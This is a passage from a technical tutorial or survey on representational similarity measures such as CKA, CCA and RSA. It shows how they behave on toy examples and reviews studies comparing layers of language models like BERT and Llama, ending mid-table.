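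RSA separated the families best, with a $d'$ of 3.95, followed by soft matching (which pairs up individual units) at 3.59, Procrustes alignment at 3.03, and linear regression at 2.02. Among the methods that fit a map between clouds, more flexible maps gave weaker separation because they can remove more of the differences between the clouds.

That counts against the freer maps only for some questions. Two models from different families may classify every image alike, yet a measure scores better on this test if it rates them as different. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed families should form clusters, although models from different families sometimes converge. Their study included no language models.

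### What a score implies about linear readouts

Theory gives a more exact link between similarity and use. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* starts from a linear readout, a weighted sum of a layer's coordinates that tries to reproduce a target. Give each sentence a target number and collect these numbers in a list $z$. For a centred cloud $A$, choose the weights $w$ that maximise the inner product of $Aw$ with $z$, minus a penalty on the size of the weights. The best weights are proportional to $A^\top z$, so the readout is proportional to

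$$AA^\top z = Kz.$$

The readout from a second cloud $B$ is proportional to $Lz$, where $L = BB^\top$, and the inner product of the two readouts is $z^\top KLz$. If the targets are random, with uncorrelated entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the average inner product is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top KLz\right] = \operatorname{tr}(KL) = \langle K, L\rangle .$$

This is the numerator of CKA, and dividing it by the typical sizes of the two readouts gives CKA. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* derives CCA's mean squared correlation in the same way, but penalises the size of the readout instead of the size of the weights.

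In the running example, suppose the target is 2 for the active dog sentence, −2 for the passive nurse sentence and 0 for the other two.

| Sentence | Target | Readout from X | Readout from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| The cat was chased by the dog | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| The nurse read the letter | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| The letter was read by the nurse | −2 | −20 | −20 |

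Both readouts get the extreme sentences right, but they give the middle two opposite signs. With a penalty on weights, the readout from X relies mostly on voice and the readout from Y mostly on event, because each is the larger coordinate in its layer. The cosine between the readouts is 0.47, the same as the CKA. Ordinary least squares would reproduce the target exactly from either layer, in line with a CCA score of 1.

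CKA is informative about behaviour if the component that takes a layer's activations as input depends mainly on the directions in which they vary most. A classifier trained briefly or on little data may do this, but a later layer with large weights on a direction with little variation does not.

The result is also an average over random targets, most of which don't correspond to any task of interest. For a particular target, the agreement can be much better or much worse than this average. For targets of length 1, the best and worst values of $z^\top KLz$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(KL+LK)$. A researcher with a particular task in mind can substitute that task's labels for $z$ and compare the readouts directly.

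Although a small Procrustes distance limits how much the readouts from two clouds can differ, the readouts can also be similar when the distance is large. This can happen when the mismatch between the clouds is spread over many directions, because each direction then contributes little to a typical readout.

### More powerful readouts

A nonlinear readout can extract information that a linear one misses. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, therefore define similarity relative to a set of permitted readouts. Two layers are functionally similar for a task if adding either layer to the other doesn't improve the best prediction a permitted readout can make.

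The readout has to be limited in some way. If a layer gives every sentence a different vector, an unlimited readout could in principle recover each sentence from its vector, so all such layers would count as equivalent, however differently they arranged the sentences.

Under their definition, stitching must be checked in both directions. The model's own intermediate layers always map an early layer to a later one, but the map back may fail if those layers discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega recommend training a map each way, dividing the joined model's accuracy by the original's, and reporting the lower of the two ratios.

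They also prove that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it. For example, two layers that match for predicting five grades of sentiment also match for predicting positive or negative. Layers that contain the same information about the entire input match for every task that depends only on the input. The guarantee requires the information to be exactly equivalent, which a CKA of 0.9 doesn't show.

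### Mapping one language encoder onto another

In *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024), Chan, Boumasmoud and colleagues prove a related guarantee for encoders, models that turn a text into a vector. They measure how well an affine map $\psi$ (a linear map followed by a shift) carries encoder $g$ onto encoder $h$. The misfit is the largest remaining gap over all possible texts $y$, after choosing the best map:

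$$d(h,g) = \inf_{\psi}\,\sup_{y}\,\lVert h(y) - \psi(g(y))\rVert .$$

Now take any linear classifier on $h$, with weights $W$. Applying it to $\psi(g(y))$ instead of $h(y)$ gives a linear classifier on $g$, because a linear map of an affine map is still affine. The classifiers' output probabilities differ by at most

$$c\,\lVert W\rVert\,d(h,g),$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the misfit is 0, everything a linear classifier can do with $h$, another can do with $g$.

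Classifiers trained on the two representations can still behave differently despite the bound. The bound grows with the classifier's weights, so if a classifier relies heavily on a direction in which the points vary little, a small misfit can cause a large change in output. The bound guarantees that a matching classifier exists, but training may not find it. In the running example, an affine map carries X exactly onto Y, yet the penalised readouts disagreed on two sentences. A classifier on $g$ may also have no match on $h$, since $g$ may contain information that $h$ lacks. Finally, the guarantee covers linear classifiers but not fine-tuning of the whole model.

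Chan and colleagues compared several similarity measures with the differences between classifiers' outputs, using 25 copies of BERT with different seeds and two other encoders, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. On a paraphrase-detection dataset, the output differences for a trained classifier had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with mean squared CCA and 0.24 with linear CKA. Chan and colleagues conclude that measures based on linear alignment track classifier outputs better than CKA does.

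The rank correlations were much lower. For CCA in the same comparison, the rank correlation was −0.001. Across four datasets, five measures and two ways of comparing outputs, 37 of the 40 rank correlations were below 0.35. A high Pearson correlation with a rank correlation near zero suggests that a few extreme pairs account for the trend, perhaps those involving ELECTRA or RoBERTa. The scores may help identify an unusual encoder, but they are poor at ranking ordinary pairs by how differently they behave.

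### Different clouds, same behaviour

The simplest way to change a layer's similarity scores without changing the network's output is to rescale some of the layer's features and correct the next step's weights to compensate. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) point out this possibility in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*. Turning X into Y is a change of this kind. Normalisation generally prevents such a correction in a transformer's residual stream, but the correction is still possible at some points inside a layer.

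Models can also retain different information that their task doesn't require. Suppose two layers each vary equally along 100 directions and share only the one that determines the answer. Their CKA is 0.01, but a classifier that reads the shared direction gives the same answers for both.

Networks that solve the same task can also differ in geometry when nobody designed them to. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* cites work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues on recurrent networks that solved the same task with similar dynamics but different geometry, and evidence from Lampinen and colleagues that the order in which a network learns several tasks can affect its geometry.

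### Similar clouds, different behaviour

Similarity scores can also be high when behaviour differs, which is more dangerous for anyone who uses a high score as reassurance. Deleting one direction from a layer with 100 directions of equal variance still leaves a CKA of 0.995 between the original and the edited copy. If that direction was the only one that distinguished negated sentences from the rest, the accuracy of a negation classifier would drop to chance on the edited copy.

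In the shortcut test, CKA hardly separated the groups of BERT models, although some had learned to rely on the added token and others had not. The researchers started the models in each group from different pretrained copies of BERT, and differences between those copies may have outweighed the effect of the shortcut. Neighbour measures separated the groups better, so the geometry partly reflected the difference in behaviour, but a researcher who computed only CKA could easily have missed it.

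### What a score can support alone

A similarity score can support a claim about how points are arranged on its own, if it clearly exceeds its chance baseline. For example, it can show that two layers place the same sentences close together, or that a model's geometry changes more between layers 5 and 10 than between layers 20 and 25. These claims apply only to the sampled sentences and to the differences the measure detects.

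Comparing two models' outputs on the same inputs tests whether they behave alike more directly than a similarity score does, and it often takes less work. The inputs should include the unusual cases that matter, because two models can agree on ordinary sentences and differ on unusual ones. To show that one layer could replace another, a researcher needs to test stitching in both directions.

Showing that a model uses some part of the geometry requires an intervention. The researcher removes or changes a direction and checks whether the output changes, using a random direction of similar size as a control. Experiments that remove syntactic and semantic directions from language models take this approach.

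A low or unchanged score can support a claim that nothing important differs only if the measure can detect differences of the relevant kind. To check this, a researcher can train a few models with a known difference of that kind, using several seeds, and see whether the measure separates them. If it doesn't, the score is not evidence that the models of interest are the same.

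## Maps of similarity across layers and models

To get an overview of a model, researchers often compare every layer with every other layer and display the scores as a grid. Each row stands for a layer of one model, and each column for a layer of the same model or of another one. Brighter cells mean higher similarity.

A bright diagonal means that only layers at similar depths arrange the sentences alike. A bright square, or block, on the diagonal marks a run of layers that all resemble one another. An abrupt border between two blocks marks where the cloud changes sharply from one layer to the next. If both axes show the same model, each diagonal cell compares a layer with itself and always has the maximum score, so only the other cells are informative.

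Blocks might correspond to stages of processing, such as one for grammar and a later one for choosing the next word. To judge whether they do, we need to know what the map of a model without stages looks like.

### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Neighbouring layers are similar almost by construction, because the residual stream is a running sum. This alone produces a diagonal. Suppose the cloud at layer 0 has variance 1 in every direction, and each layer adds an independent random vector with variance 0.1 in every direction. The variance at layer $i$ is then $V_i = 1 + 0.1i$. Later additions are unrelated to layer $i$, so the covariance between layer $i$ and a later layer $j$ is just the variance at layer $i$. With enough sentences to make chance agreement negligible,

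$$\text{CKA}(i,j) = \frac{V_i^2}{V_i V_j} = \frac{V_i}{V_j} \qquad (i \le j).$$

| | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Layer 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Layer 20 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Layer 30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The scores fall steadily with distance from the diagonal. The late layers also resemble one another more than the early ones do, although every layer adds the same amount of noise. The stream has grown by then, so each addition is smaller relative to it. Real layers don't add random vectors, but high similarity among late layers is weak evidence that they share a function.

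Plotting the similarity between each layer and the next helps when looking for a border. In this example, the curve rises smoothly from 0.91 to 0.98. A sudden dip in a real model's curve would need another explanation.

### How one direction or one sentence can make a block

CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so a single direction can create a block. Take a model with 768 dimensions, all with equal variance. Layer 5 stretches one direction to ten times its standard deviation, and layer 25 shrinks it back. Even if layer 5 changes nothing else, its CKA with layer 4 is only

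$$\frac{100 + 767}{\sqrt{768}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 767}} \approx 0.30.$$

Between layers 5 and 24, the stretched direction keeps CKA at about 0.93 even if the model replaces the content of all the other directions. The map would therefore show a uniform block even though nearly everything within it had changed. It would also show a sharp border where little had changed.

An unusual sentence can have a similar effect. Suppose that in each of two layers, 999 sentences have vectors of length 1, nearly at right angles to one another, and one more sentence has a vector of length 10. That sentence's inner product with itself is 100 in both layers, which adds $100^2 = 10{,}000$ to the overlap between them. Each of the other 999 sentences adds only 1 through its inner product with itself. In 768 dimensions, CKA between the two layers would be about 0.88 even if they arranged the other sentences in unrelated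 ways.

A researcher can check for both problems by recomputing the map without the largest directions and the longest vectors. Mutual nearest neighbours is a useful second measure because each sentence contributes at most $1/n$ of the score. A block that disappears under these checks gives no evidence about how the model arranges ordinary sentences. It was still a real feature of the clouds, though, and the model may still use the dominant direction.

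### Early maps of text models

In 2019, Abnar and colleagues used RSA to compare a layer with itself while varying how much earlier text the model could read. A high score means the layer depends little on distant context. They found that models differed greatly in how sensitive their layers were to the amount of earlier text.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, studied the effect of the training objective. They trained small transformers to translate, to predict the next word, or to restore masked or replaced words. The training text, architecture and starting weights were the same for all three tasks. They compared the models with PWCCA on more than 100,000 tokens, far more than the layers' 512 dimensions, so forced correlations were not a problem.

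At the same depth, models trained on different objectives differed far more than models trained on the same objective from different starting weights. The translation and masked-word models were closer to each other than to the next-word model. Voita and colleagues suggest two reasons: both models receive the whole sentence as input, and both have to represent the current word rather than predict the next one.

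In the translation model, the change in the cloud from each layer to the next shrank steadily with depth, as it would if the layers added random vectors of constant size. The change did not shrink steadily in the next-word and masked-word models, which is better evidence that the layers do different things.

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared layers within and between model families, using versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet with 3 to 24 layers. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of annotated English. One measure, which matched each coordinate with the most strongly correlated coordinate in another layer, gave high scores within a model and low scores between models. CKA showed considerable similarity between models too. This difference is expected, since only layers of the same model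 share their axes.

The CKA map comparing the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT had a bright diagonal, so layers at the same relative depth matched best. This pattern did not hold for every pair of models, as XLNet's lower layers were more similar to BERT's higher ones.

Models from the same family were generally more similar to each other than to models from other families. A transformer version of ELMo was closer to the original recurrent ELMo models and to GPT than to BERT and XLNet, which suggests that the training objective matters more than the building blocks. Families also tend to share training data, which could explain part of the resemblance. But similarity was higher within families even among models with random weights, so architecture must also contribute. The layers within each of these untrained models were also highly similar to each other.

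### The diagonal between separately trained models

The residual stream shared by a model's layers can't account for a diagonal between two separately trained models. It can only widen the diagonal. If layer 10 of one model matches layer 20 of another, layer 11 will probably match layer 20 fairly well too.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, looked for this diagonal in 24 models whose weights are publicly available. The models come from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and have between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the last token's vector at the end of every layer for 2,048 texts from the web, then computed the mutual nearest neighbours score, with $k = 10$ and cosine distance, for every pair of layers in every pair of models.

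For example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours for a text about ice climbing. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none.

Many of the neighbouring texts at the earlier pair of layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. A last-token vector may well reflect a text's closing words, so the agreement between these layers could be fairly superficial. Wolfram and Schein found no such feature for the later pair. They also point out that a superficial feature wouldn't explain why two models rely on it at corresponding depths and not elsewhere.

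The diagonal appeared for a wide range of models, and the best-matching layers were at roughly proportional depths, but somewhat unevenly. Between Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers matched almost one to one, many of the larger model's middle layers corresponded to just a few in the smaller one, and the late layers were all fairly similar. The best match for a layer was about as good at any depth, whereas the lower layers matched better in the older models that Wu and colleagues (2020) studied.

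To test the pattern statistically, Wolfram and Schein compared the average score near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. For models with $n$ and $m$ layers, where $n \ge m$, they counted layer $i$ of the deeper model and layer $j$ of the shallower one as near the diagonal if

$$j \le i \le j + n - m.$$

An ordinary t-test assumes that the cells are independent, but neighbouring layers share most of their content. The researchers cut each map into overlapping 5-by-5 blocks and reassembled randomly chosen blocks into 100,000 scrambled maps, which preserve the similarity between neighbouring cells but not the large-scale pattern. The real difference between the averages was statistically significant for every pair of models. The highest p-value was 0.005 with 5-by-5 blocks and 0.015 with 10-by-10 blocks.

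This result covers all the pairs, but it is less specific than it seems. For models with 32 and 42 layers, the region near the diagonal takes up 26% of the map. For models with 16 and 80 layers, both of which occur in the study, it takes up 81%, so the test mainly shows that the first layers of one model differ from the last layers of the other. Two models could also pass if their layers were of only two kinds, early and late. The evidence for a gradual progression comes from the maps themselves, where the best-matching layer in one model gets steadily deeper as the layer in the other does. Also, at least four of the 24 models are instruction-tuned versions of others in the set, so not every pair consists of independently trained models.

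Changing $k$ altered the scores but not the diagonal, which was present even at $k = 1$. Changing the inputs had a larger effect:

| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| Film reviews | The diagonal was generally present |
| English books in one model, German translations in the other | The diagonal was weak, and the middle layers matched best |
| Random strings of 100 characters | Early and late layers all resembled one another, middle layers differed between models, and there was no diagonal |

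Random strings produced no diagonal, and the early and late layers mostly grouped strings with the same last few characters. The missing diagonal helps to rule out the explanation that two models match at equal depths just because they have mixed similar amounts of context into the last token. Every layer mixes in more context for random strings too, so if that were the whole explanation, they should also produce a diagonal. Untrained copies of the models would test this explanation more directly.

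The choice of inputs can also determine whether a map shows a difference between two models. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two matched at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts that contained instructions.

### The mid-depth peak in intrinsic dimension

Cheng and colleagues combined similarity scores with estimates of each cloud's intrinsic dimension. In an evenly filled $d$-dimensional cloud, the number of points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$. A point's 64th nearest neighbour is therefore about $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as its 32nd, which is 1.07 times for $d = 10$ and 1.014 times for $d = 50$. The researchers estimated $d$ from such ratios, using neighbours at intermediate distances because noise distorts the estimate at short distances and curvature distorts it at long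 ones.

Researchers measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer in five models, using the last token of each 20-token sequence from three corpora. Each model had 32 layers and 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. In four of them, the intrinsic dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak was much lower when they shuffled the words of each corpus, and it grew during the training of Pythia, one of the five models. The peak therefore depends on both trained weights and coherent text.

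The peak tended to start earlier in models that predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between its starting layer and the average prediction error. This is weak evidence because the 15 data points come from five models, each measured on three corpora, and one of the five has an unusually late peak.

Cheng and colleagues then computed the information imbalance from each layer to three kinds of target.

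The imbalance from a layer to the first layer reached a local maximum around the peak. Sequences that are nearest neighbours in the layers near the peak are often far apart at the input, so these layers no longer group sequences mainly by surface form.

For each layer, the researchers counted how many consecutive later layers it predicts with an imbalance of at most 0.1. With 10,000 sequences, an imbalance of 0.1 means that a sequence's nearest neighbour in the earlier layer has an average rank of 500 in the later one. The count dipped around the peak, so neighbourhoods there carry over to fewer of the following layers. But the threshold is lenient, and a layer near the end has few later layers to predict.

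The imbalance to the last layer generally fell with depth, dropping quickly at the end, and had no clear relation to the peak. The peak is thus associated with a move away from the input, but not with a particular step towards the output.

In comparisons between pairs of the five models, layers at the two models' peaks in intrinsic dimension predicted each other well, but so did some pairs of layers outside the peaks. Pythia and OPT had the highest intrinsic dimensions, and their peak layers predicted the other models' layers better than those layers predicted them. All five models were of similar size, so this asymmetry can arise without a large difference in size.

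### Training objective and length of context

At first sight, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, report the opposite of a peak. They found a valley in the middle layers of Pythia, using a measure called prompt entropy. It takes the table of inner products between all the tokens of a single text, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and computes

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

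The entropy is low if most of the total lies along a few directions. The two findings are compatible because they describe different clouds. Intrinsic dimension measures how the last tokens of many texts vary, while prompt entropy measures how the tokens of one text vary.

Skean and colleagues interpret the valley as compression, with the model filtering out unneeded detail. One vector much longer than the rest could produce the same effect. If a text has 100 tokens whose vectors have equal length and are at right angles, its entropy is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Making one vector 100 times as long lowers the entropy to 0.10 without changing the other 99. The researchers found the marked drop after the steps that add to the residual stream, but only mild compression in the outputs before the addition. A few large vectors in the stream would explain this at least as well as filtering.

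They attribute the valley to training on next-token prediction, since it was strong in Pythia and absent from BERT, which learned to fill in masked words. But Mamba, which isn't a transformer, also learned to predict the next token and had a much flatter curve, so the objective alone can't explain the valley. The experiment by Voita and colleagues is better evidence that objectives matter, because they changed only the objective.

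Longer texts had higher prompt entropy, as expected, but the entropy grew more slowly once the researchers corrected for length. Cheng and colleagues repeated some of their measurements for Pythia and OPT on sequences of 128 tokens instead of 20 and got very similar results. But Baroni and colleagues found that the height of an intrinsic dimension curve depends on input length. Comparing heights across models therefore requires the same text length for every model, even if the position of the peak is more stable.

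### A large model against a small one

Acevedo and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with the much smaller Llama3-8b using information imbalance, a measure that can differ depending on the direction of the comparison. They gave both models the same English sentences, averaged the representations of the last 20 tokens, and matched layers by relative depth.

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b matched closely in the first layers. The imbalance in how well they predicted each other had a small peak at about 10% of the depth, then fell to its lowest values, and up to about the middle of the models, each predicted the other equally well. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3's layers predicted Llama3-8b's far better than the reverse. Sentences that are nearest neighbours in DeepSeek-V3's late layers therefore tend to be close in Llama3-8b's too, but Llama3-8b's nearest neighbours are often much farther apart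 in DeepSeek-V3.

Depth could produce some of this asymmetry. Acevedo and colleagues (2025) found that, within each model, late layers predicted early layers better than the reverse. They suggest that late layers contain both the meaning extracted in the middle of the model and the details about particular tokens needed to predict the next one. If layers at the same relative depth in two models are at different stages of the computation, the layer at the later stage could predict the other better for that reason alone.

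Another comparison makes this explanation unlikely for the second half. The researchers compared Llama3-8b's last layer with every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Llama3-8b's last layer was the better predictor in the first half of DeepSeek-V3, as the depth effect would suggest, but DeepSeek-V3's layers were the better predictors in the second half, even though they came earlier in relative depth.

The gap therefore seems to reflect a difference between the models, but we can't tell which difference, because they differ in architecture and training as well as size, and the study includes no other pair of a very large and a small language model. A high imbalance also doesn't imply that Llama3-8b lacks the information.

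### From a border on the map to a stage of processing

A border in the map shows that the cloud changes quickly at some depth. A researcher should first check that the border remains after removing dominant directions and unusual sentences, and that it appears on different kinds of text. To call it the start of a stage, the researcher must also show that the layers begin to do something different there.

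Probes can then show whether different information becomes readable at the same depth. Cheng and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes on every layer. In two tasks about surface form, the probes had to estimate a sentence's length and identify which of 1,000 words it contained. In the others, they had to detect two adjacent words in the wrong order, two clauses in the wrong order, or a word that didn't fit. Accuracy on the surface tasks dropped around the peak in intrinsic dimension, while accuracy on the other tasks was generally at or near its maximum within the peak.

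The most convincing detail is that both changes came later in OPT, whose peak is also later. If the probes had improved at the same layer in every model regardless of the peak, the match in the other four could easily have been a coincidence. But OPT is only one exception among five models. The probes also give little evidence of where the supposed stage ends, since accuracy on word order and coherence stayed roughly level after the peak, although word identity tended to become easier to read again.

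Voita and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for stages in their masked-word model. They sorted 5 million occurrences of common words into 10,000 clusters at each layer and estimated how much information a token's cluster carried about the input word. This information declined through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. They describe the decline as a phase of gathering context and the recovery as a phase of reconstructing the word. This estimate identifies what the layers lose and regain, which a similarity score does not, but it depends on how well the clusters represent the vectors.

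A researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing layers, to show that the model uses this information. Cheng and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which late layers resembled one another more than early layers did, and removing late layers, except the last, did less damage than removing early ones. These results fit the maps but are weak evidence for stages, because a layer that adds little to the residual stream will resemble its neighbours and do little damage when removed, whether or not it belongs to a stage.

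A better test would check whether removing layers around the peak damages grammar in particular. If those layers analyse grammar, removing some of them should harm grammatical judgements more than removing the same number of layers elsewhere does, and more than it harms tasks that depend on surface form. The layers removed for comparison should change the cloud by a similar amount. Cheng and colleagues leave layer-removal experiments to future work, so the causal role of the peak remains an open question.

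## Correlating layers with linguistic descriptions

A reference geometry is a table of distances between sentences, computed from a linguistic description of them. Comparing a layer with a reference geometry can help show which property of the sentences shapes their arrangement in that layer. If a layer's distances correlate with a table that depends only on syntax trees, sentences with similar trees tend to lie close together in that layer.

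### From a description to a table of distances

The simplest description of a sentence is a list of features, such as voice, tense and whether the subject is plural. Each feature gives a table of distances between sentences. The distance between two sentences is 0 if they have the same value and 1 if they don't or, for a numerical feature such as word frequency, the difference between the two values.

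Syntax trees are harder to reduce to a list, but a tree kernel can measure how much two of them overlap. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, use a kernel that Collins and Duffy introduced in 2002. It counts the fragments that two trees have in common. A fragment is any connected piece of a tree that doesn't split up a grammar rule, so a fragment that includes a noun phrase's determiner must also include its noun. For a node $n_1$ in one tree and a node $n_2$ in the other, the count is

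$$C(n_1,n_2) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the nodes expand by different rules} \\ \lambda & \text{if they expand by the same rule, into a single word} \\ \lambda\prod_{c}\bigl(1 + C(c_1,c_2)\bigr) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the product runs over the matching nodes $c_1$ and $c_2$ directly below $n_1$ and $n_2$. Adding up the counts for all pairs of nodes gives $K(T_1,T_2)$. Dividing this by $\sqrt{K(T_1,T_1)\,K(T_2,T_2)}$ gives a similarity of 1 for identical trees, and subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance. A $\lambda$ below 1 reduces the weight of large fragments.

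For English, Chrupała and Alishahi first replaced every word with the same placeholder, so that only structure counts. In the running example, the two active sentences then have identical trees, and so do the two passive ones. With a standard treebank analysis and $\lambda = 1$, $K$ is 90 between two active trees, 340 between two passive trees, and 30 between an active and a passive tree. The similarity between the active and passive structures is therefore $30/\sqrt{90\cdot 340} \approx 0.17$. It rises to 0.63 with $\lambda = 0.5$, because the trees share mainly small fragments, such as noun phrases.

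The reference can also come from another network trained only to tag words, for instance with their parts of speech. The researcher records this network's internal vectors for the same text. These vectors are a less pure reference than a tree kernel because they also retain information that the tags don't require. Human behaviour can also be the reference. Abdou and colleagues (2019) used RSA to relate language encoders to eye-tracking data on how difficult people found a text.

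### Why competing descriptions must be fitted together

For the running example, the descriptions "differs in voice" and "differs in event" give the following values.

| Pairs | Differs in voice | Differs in event | Distance in X | Squared distance in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two dog sentences; the two nurse sentences | 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| The two active sentences; the two passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
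| The two pairs that differ in both | 1 | 1 | 4.47 | 20 |

X's distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the voice description and −0.34 with the event description, although X contains both voice and event. A reader who saw only the event correlation might conclude that X places sentences about the same event far apart.

The correlation with event is negative because the sample is tiny. Two different sentences about the same event must differ in voice here, so every pair that matches in event lies 4 apart. If each of the four points of X stood for many sentences, some pairs would match in both event and voice, and the correlation with event would be about 0.35. The correlation therefore depends on the mix of sentences as well as on the layer.

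Regressing the squared distances on both descriptions at once avoids this problem:

$$\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2 = 16\cdot[\text{voice differs}] + 4\cdot[\text{event differs}].$$

The fit is exact because voice and event shift the points of X at right angles, so their squared contributions add up by Pythagoras's theorem. The weights are the squared distances that voice and event each contribute. Plain distances don't add up this way, since 4.47 is less than 4 + 2.

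Fitting descriptions together in one regression matters most when the features are correlated. Suppose a layer separates questions from statements and encodes nothing else. Suppose also that a large corpus has equal numbers of questions and statements, with 90% of the questions in the present tense and 90% of the statements in the past. Differences in tense alone would then correlate at 0.64 with the layer's squared distances, but a regression on both features would give tense a weight of 0.

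Regression can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. Both passive sentences in the running example have seven words and both active ones have five, so the weight of 16 could reflect length instead of voice. Separating the two would require sentences that break this pattern, such as the short passive "The cat was chased".

### Language models against taggers

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, studied when a language model acquires different kinds of linguistic information by comparing it with taggers. They trained a two-layer recurrent language model on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and trained recurrent taggers to predict the next word's tag instead of the next word. After each epoch of the language model's training, they used SVCCA to compare its layers with those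 of the trained taggers on 191,000 tokens.

Two baselines help interpret the scores. A second language model with different random starting weights reached a similarity of only about 0.64 to the first, which is a realistic ceiling. Taggers trained on randomly shuffled tags still scored above 0, probably because both networks process the same text.

In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to a part-of-speech tagger and less similar to taggers that labelled words with semantic categories. The topic tagger, which predicted which of 100 Wikipedia articles a word came from, had the lowest similarity, and that similarity took the longest to level off. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns parts of speech earlier than topic.

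The references differ in ways that weaken this ranking. The topic tagger was right only 36% of the time, so its vectors may describe topic poorly. Its similarity to the language model also stayed below that of a tagger trained on shuffled topics. The best-matching part-of-speech tagger was trained on Wikipedia articles that were also in the language model's training data, whereas the semantic taggers were trained on a different corpus. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that the shared text may raise the similarity.

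The comparison revealed changes that probes missed. Probe accuracy stayed fairly level throughout training, while the language model kept improving and its layers kept changing. The language model's input word vectors became less similar to those of the taggers over time. Saphra and Lopez suggest that all the networks first learn simple properties of words that help with any language task, and that the language model later replaces these with more specialised ones.

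### Syntax trees as the reference

Chrupała and Alishahi first tested tree kernels on arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), whose structure follows a known grammar. They trained a recurrent network to rewrite each expression with the operators in front, a task that depends on the expression's tree structure. With $\lambda = 0.5$, RSA between the network's final states and the tree kernel was 0.53, compared with −0.33 for an untrained copy.

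They attribute the negative score to a difference in overall level, since most pairs of expressions were far apart under the kernel but close together in the untrained network. This can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation ignores overall levels. Length is another possible cause, because long expressions all end in closing brackets, which may leave an untrained recurrent network in similar final states, even though large trees tend to share only a small proportion of their fragments.

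Whatever the cause, the network's score was −0.33 before training, so its score of 0.53 after training understates how much it learned. Another network, trained to predict only the depth of the tree, scored −0.06. That is well above −0.33, which suggests the network learned something about tree structure, even though a score near zero would suggest otherwise if read alone.

They then compared encoders' representations of 2,002 English sentences from weblogs, emails, reviews and similar sources with the sentences' syntax trees. The encoders included a 24-layer version of BERT, for which they represented each sentence by the vector of the special token that BERT adds at the start.

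| Encoder | RSA, $\lambda = 0.5$ | RSA, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, with no model | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Untrained BERT, best layer | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Trained BERT, last layer | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Trained BERT, best layer | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Word counts contain no information about word order, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ they matched the trees better than BERT's last layer did. Sentence length may explain this, since longer sentences have both more words and larger trees. Giving full weight to large fragments removed the advantage of word counts, while the best layer of trained BERT still scored 0.18. The scores peaked between layers 15 and 22, depending on the method and $\lambda$, and then declined.

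Chrupała and Alishahi also propose a version of RSA that works more like a probe. It represents each sentence by its similarities to 200 reference sentences, measured once in the layer and once with the kernel. A regression then predicts the kernel similarities from the layer similarities. At $\lambda = 1$, untrained BERT scored 0.52 by this method and trained BERT 0.60, compared with −0.07 and 0.18 for ordinary RSA. Much of the information about tree similarity was therefore available before training, even though it hardly affected which sentences were close together.

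### Rival dependencies in BERT

A correlation of 0.18 is hard to interpret alone, but we can compare it with the score of a competing description. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, asked which nouns affect the vector that BERT gives to a verb. In "The doctors by the cars are ugly", the subject of "are" is "doctors", but "cars" is closer to the verb. If BERT relied mainly on proximity, "cars" should affect the vector for "are" more than "doctors" does.

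They built each reference from GloVe vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context. The first reference joined the verb's vector to its subject's, the second joined it to the other noun's, and the third joined it to that of a random noun not in the sentence. They compared each reference with BERT's last layer on 100 random samples of 200 sentences. They also ran the same test on pronouns, comparing the noun a pronoun refers to with the other noun in the sentence.

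| Word whose BERT vectors they compared | Subject, or noun the pronoun refers to | Other noun in the sentence | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
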